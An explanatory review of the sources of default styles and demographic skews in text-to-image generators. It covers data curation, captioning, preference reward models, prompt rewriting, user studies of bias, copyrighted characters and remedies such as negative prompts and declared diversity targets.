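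*Z-Image* (2025) describes another open model, whose developers went further from the web's proportions. They built a map of concepts from Wikipedia and their own captions, removed those that can't be drawn, and gave extra weight to those that users often ask for. Each training picture then got a sampling weight based on the concepts in its caption. The frequency of a subject in training therefore depends partly on demand. If many users ask for anime, the model will train on more of it, however much the crawl contains.

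The same developers looked for gaps by testing the model. When they asked for "squirrel fish", a Chinese dish, the model combined a squirrel with a fish, so they searched their collection for pictures of the dish. They tried to make up for the small number of pictures of rare things on the web by adding one concept at a time.

Other developers have disclosed less about proportions. *Lens* (2026) lists four sources for about 800 million pictures: public real pictures, public synthetic ones, a private collection with many posters and slides, and text pasted on backgrounds. The Qwen-Image and Z-Image developers tried to exclude AI-generated pictures, but they make up about 13% of *MONET*.

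Choosing pictures carefully doesn't remove the crawl's influence. *MONET* kept fewer than 4% of its 2.9 billion candidate images, and its team used a vision-language model to describe the people in about 5 million of those it kept. European and North American settings still dominated. Men and women were roughly balanced, but children and old people were scarce. The team selected for quality, safety and variety but didn't try to balance countries, so these results don't show whether the skew would survive an attempt to correct it.

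### Captions written by software

Developers also choose the captions for training pictures, which may affect unrequested drawings more than the number of drawings in the data does. One painting in *MONET* came from the web with the caption "Stormy Seas off the West Coast", which doesn't mention that it is a painting. Four captioning models all described it as a painting or a piece of art, but none of them described a picture of a family with a newborn baby as a photograph.

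If this is typical, software labels drawings and leaves photographs unmarked, so a prompt that doesn't mention a style resembles the captions of photographs.

Qwen-Image's developers trained on original web captions, captions written by a model, and combinations of the two. They kept the web captions partly because these name plants and cartoon characters that the captioning model can't identify. For the successor model, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes four kinds of caption. General captions describe the whole scene, text captions transcribe slides and comics, structured captions lay out the parts of a diagram, and knowledge captions add background information that the picture doesn't show.

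None of these developers has published a count of unrequested drawings before and after such a change. The effect on defaults is still a prediction, based on the theory and a handful of example captions.

### Scores learned from human preferences

After a model's main training, most developers now adjust it with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a picture. Reward models learn from large datasets in which people picked the best of several AI-generated pictures or ranked them. Developers use the scores to tune a generator, choose the best of several pictures, or compare systems. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers, for instance, tuned it with separate rewards for attractiveness, prompt match and portrait quality.

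Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what several popular reward models do to pictures of people. They used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which a picture starts:

best starting noise = the ε that maximises R(G(ε, p), p)

The generator makes a picture from the prompt, and a reward model scores it. The software then works out how to change the noise to raise the score, and repeats the process. Because the generator and the prompt stay the same, the reward determines which way the picture changes.

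The prompts in one experiment named a person's race and gender and an ordinary activity, such as holding a phone. A classifier checked each picture for sexual content before and after the adjustment. With PickScore, the reward model with the largest effect, the share of flagged pictures rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Another experiment used prompts that don't specify race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". The researchers first searched for noise that would lead the generator to draw, for example, an Asian woman, and then maximised the reward.

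| Reward model | Non-White people who became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who started out White almost always stayed White. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women also turned into men.

Part of this change could be the generator returning to its usual output. The researchers had to search for the starting noise because these generators rarely draw an Asian woman for "doctor", so almost any change to the noise might lead back to the usual White doctor. Two results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers changed the noise to minimise the reward instead, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. The reward models HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest in ready-made pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest".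 The direction of the change is therefore well supported, but the percentages probably overstate the effect of the rewards alone. Software also assigned all the race labels, by comparing each picture with photographs of people who had stated their own race.

### Prettier faces

Human raters can unintentionally skew a reward model. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, showed 47 people sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by their own aesthetic preference, and all later rated how attractive each face was.

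The analysis covered only the two real photographs in each set, which should differ little in technical quality. People tended to give a higher rank to the one they found more attractive, even when they were told to judge only quality. The tendency was stronger when they were told to rank by preference.

The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard like LMArena, where people vote between two systems' pictures. Attractive AI-generated faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 points, equivalent to winning two votes in three. More attractive real faces beat less attractive generated ones by only 12 points. A developer could therefore climb such a ranking by making its model generate more attractive people.

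Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models had picked up the same tendency by editing 100 faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time. For four of the five models trained on human preferences, the score correlated more strongly with attractiveness than with any other attribute, at 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its raters' instructions put more weight on fidelity and less on taste.

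CLIP and LAION's aesthetic model, which hadn't learned from such choices, served as controls. Attractiveness wasn't among the five attributes most closely linked to either model's score. The aesthetic model's score rose with blond hair and earrings, however, and fell with a moustache. This fits Taylor and colleagues' finding about women in captions, though Mannering and colleagues see no pattern in it.

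Rewards can even override what a user asks for. The generator PixArt-α initially followed the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", making pictures that a classifier scored at 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of maximising the HPSv2.1 reward, the score was 0.87. Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same reward made its faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

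This skew looks easier to correct than one in the training data. Mannering and colleagues added a small term to the reward model's score that depends on the face's attractiveness. They chose its size so that the corrected score contained as little information as possible about attractiveness while changing little overall. For one reward model and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested the correction on finished pictures but did not retrain a generator with it.

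Web data also influences preference scores, because the developers of PickScore and HPS built them by further training CLIP, which was trained on web data. But CLIP had a weaker effect on race than HPS did, and no clear link with attractiveness, so the preference data must have added something. Neither team counted drawings, and it is unknown whether preference tuning makes a model more or less likely to produce a cartoon nobody asked for.

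### Cartoons as a safety measure

Sometimes a company makes its image system produce cartoons on purpose. Stability AI's *Why are my generated images defaulting to cartoon style?* is a help page for users who asked for a public figure, or for an artist's style, and got a cartoon. The system estimates whether a request involves a public figure and, if its confidence is moderate, changes the request to a "stylized" one to prevent realistic fake photographs.

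A cartoon of this sort doesn't result from the number of cartoons in the training data. If anything, the data would make a realistic likeness more likely, because the web is full of photographs of famous people and Stable Diffusion learned many of their faces. The safeguard acts on a suspicion, so it will presumably sometimes affect people who aren't famous, such as someone who shares a politician's name. Stability AI doesn't report how often such errors happen or how many requests it changes.

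### Prompts that software rewrites

Many products pass the user's prompt to a language model, called a prompt enhancer, which writes a longer one for the generator. Z-Image's developers used captions expanded by an enhancer in the last stage of the generator's training. They say the enhancer makes up for the limited knowledge of a fairly small model. Qwen-Image-2.0 also has an enhancer. If an enhancer turns "a cat" into a paragraph about soft light and a shallow depth of field, the result will be a photograph whatever the training data contain, while a mention of bold outlines will produce a drawing.

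Companies have also made hidden changes to prompts or to the system to alter who appears in pictures. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) collects the public record of these changes. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to DALL·E 2 so that prompts describing a person without giving race or gender would produce pictures reflecting the diversity of the world's population. In December 2023, Derek Leben extracted instructions from ChatGPT that required it to specify people's gender and ancestry and to give different ancestries equal probability. The rule was gone a month later, but while it applied, it affected the mix of people in ChatGPT's pictures at least as much as any dataset did.

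In January 2024, a developer reported that a prompt about a girl called Kate making pizza with friends had come back with five ethnic identities assigned to the children. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after results it called "embarrassing and wrong". It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

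OpenAI's API now returns the rewritten text in a field named revised_prompt, so developers can check what the generator received. People who use the chat product can't see it directly. Popular AI also cites a study, summarised by Microsoft Research, in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce given pictures. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of the advantage DALL·E 3 had over DALL·E 2. Rewriting adds details the user didn't ask for, which helps when the request is vague but hurts when the user has a particular picture in mind.

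### Telling the causes apart

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes a system that sorts the model's failures by cause. If the model lacks knowledge, software searches the training data for similar pictures to check whether they are scarce, and adds more. If preference tuning caused the failure, the developers adjust the reward. If the model can draw the thing but misinterpreted the request, they change the prompt enhancer. They don't report how many failures fall into each group, which would be the best available evidence of how much of the trouble comes from the data.

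Outsiders can do something similar by changing one stage at a time.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | Replace the famous name with an invented one and describe the same person | The cartoons disappear |
| Prompt rewriting | Send the original prompt straight to the generator | The skew disappears |
| Reward model | Compare versions from before and after preference tuning, with the same prompts | Only the tuned version has the skew |
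| Filter | Compare pass rates, or train one model on filtered and one on unfiltered data | Pass rates differ, and only the filtered model has the skew |
| Crawl | Count the candidates before filtering, using captions that resemble the prompt | The skew is already there |

The tests for rewriting and for rewards require an open model, and the last two tests also require the data. More than one test can be positive, because each stage multiplies the odds from the previous stage. In OpenAI's images of CEOs, for example, men were a majority with the unfiltered model and a larger majority after filtering.

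Outsiders can already rule out several causes of skew in the early Stable Diffusion models. Version 1.5 uses no prompt rewriter when run at home, and its developers did not tune it with a reward model, yet most of the people it generated in Gupta and Brown's test were men. The aesthetic filter is also unlikely to be the main reason for the model's gender defaults. Girrbach and colleagues' counts from LAION-400M, which had not passed through an aesthetic filter, closely matched the gender of the people that version 1.5's predecessors generated. If the filter had changed which words go with men and which with women, the match would have been much poorer. However, LAION-400M had passed through a CLIP filter, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the crawl from that of CLIP. Separating them would require a count of the images that CLIP rejected.

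## Effects on the people who use the models

The cause of a skew matters less to users than whether the image is useful. Counts of training images can't measure usefulness, because two people can want different things from the same prompt. Two studies showed users images and asked what they thought of them.

### East Asian women, judged by East Asian users

In *Imagining the Far East*, Lan, An and colleagues (2025) gave 36 people from China, Japan and South Korea the task of "drawing an attractive East Asian woman" with three generators. Participants wrote their own prompts in English, with a dictionary and a list of suggested words. Afterwards they went through their pictures one by one with an interviewer, explained whether they saw any bias, and rated each generator from 0 to 100.

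| Generator | Satisfactory pictures | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 6 | 52.7% | 72.2 |
| DALL-E 3 | 49.6% | 62.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.4% | 52.3 |

Participants called 43.7% of the 675 pictures satisfactory, and no participant got a satisfactory picture on the first attempt. The overall percentage depends on how much people used each generator. Judging by the figures, only about a fifth of the pictures came from Stable Diffusion. If all three generators had produced equal numbers of pictures, the overall satisfactory share would have been 39%. Stable Diffusion's percentage is based on roughly 110 to 160 pictures, but the gap between it and the other two generators is far too wide to be due to chance.

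The researchers sorted the complaints into 18 kinds and four broader patterns.

| Pattern | Complaints | Most frequent examples | Generator with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westernisation | 144 | Heavy makeup, sharp faces, deep-set eyes | DALL-E 3 |
| Sexualisation and feminisation | 64 | Revealing clothes, porcelain skin, youth | Stable Diffusion 3 |
| Overused or misused cultural symbols | 63 | Traditional dress, mixing up of countries | Midjourney 6 |
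| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes | Stable Diffusion 3 |

None of the 18 kinds of bias involves anime or other drawings. Large eyes, pointed chins and flawless skin are common in anime, but the participants who objected to the eyes and chins called them Western. The study therefore offers no evidence that unrequested anime bothered these users. It is also weak evidence that anime never appeared, because Lan and colleagues didn't count drawings, and a participant who got one may have asked for a photograph next time without calling it a bias.

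Several participants did not get the images they explicitly asked for. One asked Midjourney for modern clothes and got ancient costumes. The same person tried "plump", "fat", "chubby" and a weight of 80 kilograms on DALL-E, but it kept producing slim women. Another asked all three generators for a beautiful middle-aged Chinese woman and got either young women or young women with a few wrinkles. This looks like entanglement, since few training pictures with a caption like "beautiful Chinese woman" may show anyone older or heavier.

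Some complaints were about taste. Participants generally preferred fair skin, and some counted tanned skin as a bias, although many East Asian women have it. Such a picture is accurate even though it differs from what the user hoped for. The word "attractive" invites judgements of this kind, as does asking people to look for bias. The participants were 23 years old on average, and all had a college education. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether European users asking for European women would have been any happier.

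### Fifty pictures of "a person"

For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 50 pictures from the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person". The prompt came from an earlier study, *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023). They then recruited 133 people online, who each chose 20 of the pictures and arranged them in a diamond of eight rows, with the picture closest to their expectations alone in the top row and the one furthest from them alone in the bottom row.

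For comparison, the researchers calculated each picture's average cosine similarity to the other 49. A high average means the picture is typical of what the model produces for the prompt. The typical pictures were mostly not the ones people had expected. Four of the five most typical appeared in only 31 to 39 of the 133 diamonds, whereas random choice would have put each picture in about 53. The third most typical did even worse, with 39 people placing it in the bottom cell. The picture that people most often put in the top two rows ranked 40th out of 50 for typicality.

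The ranking shows that the model's most typical person wasn't the one most of these people had in mind. It doesn't support the large gap between expectations and outputs that Ghosh and colleagues describe. A diamond ranking always has a bottom cell, so somebody's least expected picture may still have been acceptable. People also disagreed with one another, and the most popular picture reached the top cell for only 14 of them. The similarity scores all lay between 0.67 and 0.83, so the "typical" and "untypical" pictures weren't very different by that measure.

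The researchers also interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users, who looked at the model's pictures of people of their own nationality and gender. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of two sets of 50 pictures. A Bangladeshi woman saw no women among the pictures of a "person from Bangladesh". An Egyptian woman thought the model was stuck in the time of the pharaohs. Three nonbinary participants objected that the pictures of nonbinary people looked like slightly altered women. The similarity scores were consistent with this objection, at 0.64 to 0.78 with the pictures of women and 0.38 to 0.46 with those of men.

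A Venezuelan woman had the strongest reaction. Eight of the 50 pictures for "woman from Venezuela" were black squares, which Stable Diffusion's safety filter puts in place of pictures it classifies as too explicit. When she learned this, she was too angry to talk for the first few minutes of the task.

Ghosh and colleagues class these reactions under four harms: erasure (leaving a group out), stereotyping, disparagement (treating a group as worth less) and dehumanisation. These categories don't capture a distinction made by an Indian man from a city. He thought it reasonable that most of the pictures looked rural, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he had expected one or two to look like him. Over a third of Indians live in cities, so he expected far less than a proportional share.

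Eight of the 14 interviewees were women, which the researchers acknowledge makes complaints about missing women more likely. The sample is too small to estimate how common any of these harms are. All the prompts contained the word "photo", so the models were unlikely to produce an unrequested drawing.

### The Lensa avatars

The best-known complaint by a single user came from Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review. In December 2022 she tried Lensa, a Prisma Labs app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into avatars. Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless and another 14 had very skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. Many resembled generic Asian women from anime or video games, and she couldn't recognise herself in them.

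A colleague of Heikkilä's with Chinese heritage got about as many sexualised pictures as Heikkilä did, while a white colleague got far fewer. Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa's AI portraits* describes a similar account by Mia Mercado, a writer who is half white and half Filipina. Most of her avatars showed "an ambiguously Asian woman", often with a large chest.

Heikkilä traced the problem to the training data. A few months earlier, she had searched LAION-5B for "Asian", and almost all the results were pornography. A spokesperson for Stability AI said the more often such a scene repeats in the data, the stronger the association becomes. Prisma Labs also blamed the unfiltered web and said it could not have consciously introduced any bias of its own.

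Other details point to the app. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion with a safety filter, which Lensa didn't seem to be using. When Heikkilä told the app that she was a man, the pictures mostly showed her clothed and in neutral poses, several times in a white coat, although she also reports some female nudes. MIT Technology Review (2022) suggests in its newsletter that the male setting applied a different set of prompts.

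That comparison is the most informative part of the case, because the face stayed the same while the setting changed. If the newsletter is right about the prompts, Prisma Labs' own prompts made a large difference. The training data can still explain why the female prompts led to nudity so easily, and why they seem to have done so more for Asian women than for a white one. That explanation would fit Schramowski and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced far more nudity for Japan than for the average country. Both explanations are probably right, but Prisma's leaves out the company's own role.

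A single case can prove that a product did something and that it could happen to an ordinary user, but not how often it happens. Heikkilä's 100 avatars all came from one person's selfies, so they count as one observation when estimating a rate. Lensa also hid its prompts, so Heikkilä could not add "photo" or "fully clothed" and try again.

### Characters that nobody named

A default can also put a company's intellectual property into a user's picture. Several generators draw Nintendo's Mario when given only the words "videogame, plumber". This is a more extreme case of the mechanism that produces anime for "girl with a sword", because nearly all the pictures paired with "videogame, plumber" show a single character.

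*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how often image models produce copyrighted characters, using 50 popular ones, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Monkey D. Luffy, the hero of the anime *One Piece*. Most of the tests used an open generator called Playground v2.5, and GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures, judged whether each picture showed the character.

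Prompts that included the character's name produced about 60% of the characters. Descriptions of around 60 words without the name produced about 48%, so the name added surprisingly little. GPT-4V, which judged whether the images showed the characters, was right 82.5% of the time, so both figures are approximate.

The team then looked for the shortest prompts that would work. A language model proposed words that fit each character's appearance, and the researchers ranked the words in several ways, including by how close each word was to the character's name according to the generator's text encoder and by how often the two occurred together in a large body of text, such as the captions of LAION's English collection. The LAION ranking worked best, and twenty words chosen this way produced more characters than the 60-word descriptions did. Caption counts thus predicted which harmless-looking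 words would make the generator produce a character, which is good evidence that the link comes from web captions.

The experiment doesn't measure how often users get these characters by accident. The researchers were trying to trigger the characters and picked very famous ones, and few people type 20 words that all happen to fit Batman. The worrying cases for users are two-word prompts like the plumber one. The paper gives examples of these but doesn't estimate how common they are in ordinary use. The researchers warn that users may be liable for such pictures even if they never intended to make them.

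Rewriting the prompt is a common safeguard, and DALL-E 3 uses it. Researchers imitated it by giving GPT-4 the instructions that DALL-E 3's rewriter follows. GPT-4 changed "Mario" to a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. This removed the name but kept nearly all the other details that lead to Mario, which helps explain why rewriting alone often failed.

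### The dispute over Midjourney's data

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over pictures of their characters. On 29 September 2026, a judge approved an agreement on how Midjourney must hand over its training data, according to *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) on PayAuthors, a news page that tracks such lawsuits. The company must copy every image and video dataset used for versions 4 to 8 of its image model, with the captions, into storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing.

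The studios' experts could use the data to answer questions that tests of Midjourney's pictures can't, such as how many training pictures show Elsa and which captions go with them. But they have no reason to count anime pictures or work out what share of the engineers shown are women, and the public may never see what they find.

The case was still undecided in mid-October. A deadline for private mediation, reported in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025), had passed on 19 August without ending it. In July, Midjourney asked the court to throw out the claim of contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging other people to infringe. It relied on a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers do. The studios reply, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner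 Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The motion affects users indirectly because it concerns how much responsibility the company can bear for a picture of Elsa when someone else wrote the prompt.

Japanese rights holders have made a related complaint about video. In October 2025 the Content Overseas Distribution Association, a trade body whose members include Studio Ghibli, asked OpenAI to stop training its video generator Sora 2 on its members' works without permission. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes how Disney instead announced a deal that December to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars for use in Sora for three years.

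### People who want anime

Many users want image models only for anime. They have their own models, such as Illustrious, and their own sources of training pictures. The best-known source is Danbooru, a site where users upload anime art and tag what each picture shows. *AnimeDL-2M* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 639,268 drawings from Danbooru in its dataset for detecting AI-generated anime.

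Tags make better training captions than most alt text. Danbooru's users tag each image with the hair colour, pose, clothes and character's name. A model trained on such tags can learn to vary each of these separately, which gives the person using it much finer control.

Zhu and colleagues also collected pictures from Civitai, a site where hobbyists share models and the pictures they make with them. After removing models with "realistic" tags and very explicit ones, they had 9,071 anime models, derived from 14 families of general models, including several versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1. They write that they started from the 100 highest-rated anime models, which can't be right if 9,071 remained, so the number is only a rough guide to the size of this community. The downsides they mention of the community's work are copyright violations and AI pictures that people pass off as hand-drawn.

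Anime fans who can train a model may not need a web crawl full of drawings. Ren and colleagues' photograph-only generator learned a painter's style from a few dozen works or fewer, and Danbooru offers hundreds of thousands of drawings, though nobody has tested whether anime is as easy to add as painting. People who type "anime" into a general product can't train a model themselves, so they depend much more on the crawl. But they only need the model to draw anime when the prompt asks for it.

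The best default depends on how many users want each style. Suppose that 60% of the people who type "girl with a sword" want anime, the rest want photographs, and the generator offers four pictures at a time. If 60% of its pictures are anime, 97% of the anime fans and 87% of the others get at least one picture in the style they wanted. If guidance raises the share of anime to 93%, as in the earlier example, almost every anime fan gets one, but only 25% of the others do. The amplification therefore helps very few anime fans and means that most of the others have to write another prompt.

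### Naming what you want, or what you don't

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, and for styles it should work well. In the invented example from the theory, adding "photo" cut the share of anime from 60% to about 3%. None of the studies described here has measured this effect for drawings. For people, results are mixed. Raza and colleagues found that asking for diversity could change a set of pictures substantially, but Lan and colleagues' participants couldn't get a plump woman from DALL-E however they worded the prompt. Naming a feature probably works if the training pictures show it in many combinations and fails if they hardly ever do. Changing the prompt also takes repeated attempts. Lan and colleagues' participants made nearly 19 pictures each and liked about eight.

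Many generators also accept a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture. It works through guidance, where the prediction for a negative prompt n replaces the one made without a caption:

guided prediction = ε̂(x, t, n) + w · [ε̂(x, t, c) − ε̂(x, t, n)]

With the same simplification as before, that each style behaves as a block, the odds become:

odds of anime = (odds under the prompt)^w / (odds under the negative prompt)^(w − 1)

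For "girl with a sword", the odds that a picture is anime are 1.5. Suppose that 98% of pictures captioned "anime" are anime, which gives odds of 49 under the negative prompt. At w = 2 the odds fall to 1.5² / 49, or about 0.05, so around 4% of the pictures are anime, compared with 93% without the negative prompt. At w = 1 the negative prompt cancels out and the share stays at 60%, so generators that run without guidance can't use negative prompts this way. In generators that use guidance, the negative prompt adds no time, because guidance already needs two predictions per step.

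He and colleagues tried negative prompts that listed a copyrighted character's name and words that tend to produce the character, such as "red hat" for Mario. They also scored whether the picture still showed what the user had asked for in general terms, such as a cartoon mouse in place of Mickey, because a generator that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score. Rewriting the prompt and adding a negative prompt balanced avoiding the character and meeting the request better than rewriting alone. A negative prompt probably also suppresses whatever usually accompanies the unwanted thing. Excluding "anime" may remove some bright colours, and a user who excludes "red hat" to avoid Mario can't get a red hat on another character.

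### Changing the model

Users of open models can also add an adapter, which can supply a style that no prompt brings out. They have to find a published adapter, or collect example pictures and pay to train one.

They can also switch to a version that hobbyists have tuned for photorealism, which should put an end to unrequested drawings. But that can make another skew worse. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, measured skin tones in pictures of 30 occupations from several generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision, a photorealistic model derived from it. They sorted the faces into light, medium and dark and calculated how far the shares were from a target:

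error = (light − target)² + (medium − target)² + (dark − target)²

With a target of one third for each group, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average error of 0.039, which is about as uneven as shares of 49%, 25% and 25%. Realistic Vision's average error was 0.129, about as uneven as shares of 63%, 19% and 19%. In Realistic Vision's pictures of high-status jobs such as doctor, fewer than 2% of the people had dark skin, compared with over 48% in its pictures of low-status jobs.

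### Prompting toward a declared target

Nizam and Davis measured these skews to test a remedy. The user specifies what mix of people the pictures should show, which can be equal shares, the user's own figures, or statistics that a language model looks up and presents with its sources and level of confidence. The software then divides the pictures among several prompts in those proportions. For 30 pictures of a doctor with equal shares of three skin tones, it would run "a doctor with light skin", "a doctor with medium skin" and "a doctor with dark skin" ten times each. The method doesn't change the generator, so it also works with closed products.

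| Generator | Average error, ordinary prompts | Average error, equal shares requested |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The error fell by two thirds to nine tenths. The paper's percentage improvements for DALL-E 2's three groups of jobs don't match its error figures, but the averages do. With Realistic Vision, the share of dark-skinned people in high-status jobs rose from under 2% to 30%.

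These errors are a slightly unfair measure of the method. For many jobs, the software's prompts specified equal shares of ethnic groups, but Nizam and Davis measured skin tone. Equal numbers of Black, White and Asian doctors wouldn't necessarily divide equally among the three skin-tone groups, so even a generator that followed every prompt could miss the target.

Two older methods made Realistic Vision's pictures more uneven. EntiGen, which adds fixed phrases about diversity to a prompt, raised the average error from 0.129 to 0.378, and ITI-GEN, which learns its additions from reference pictures, raised it to 0.335. With EntiGen, 93% of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin. Nizam and Davis explain that people often mention dark skin in captions but rarely mention light skin, so "dark skin" has a strong effect on the model and "light skin" has little. A third method, Fair Diffusion,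 steers the generator internally and lowered the average error to 0.086. Its error for middle-status jobs was 0.009, compared with 0.027 for the declared targets, but it made the results for low-status jobs worse than before.

Nizam and Davis's method must depend at least partly on the model's own tendencies, although they write that it meets the target regardless of them. A generator that ignored "light skin" in other prompts would also ignore it in theirs. Consistent with this, Realistic Vision's largest remaining error, 0.039, was for low-status jobs, where the model tends to produce dark skin and the prompts have to shift it towards light.

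The method's language model adds only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for each new prompt. Phrases about skin or ethnicity may also change the clothes, setting or expression in an image, but Nizam and Davis didn't check for this. Participants in Lan and colleagues' study saw a similar effect when they asked for a Japanese or Korean woman and got a kimono or a shop selling traditional dress.

A declared target also works only across a set of pictures. It can balance the illustrations in a textbook, but for someone who wants one portrait of a doctor, equal shares of three skin tones only give each a one-in-three chance. It is simpler for that person to choose the skin tone than to leave it to chance. A target would also be easy to apply to styles. A generator that offers four pictures for "a cat" could prompt for two photographs and two drawings, and nearly everyone would find something they wanted.
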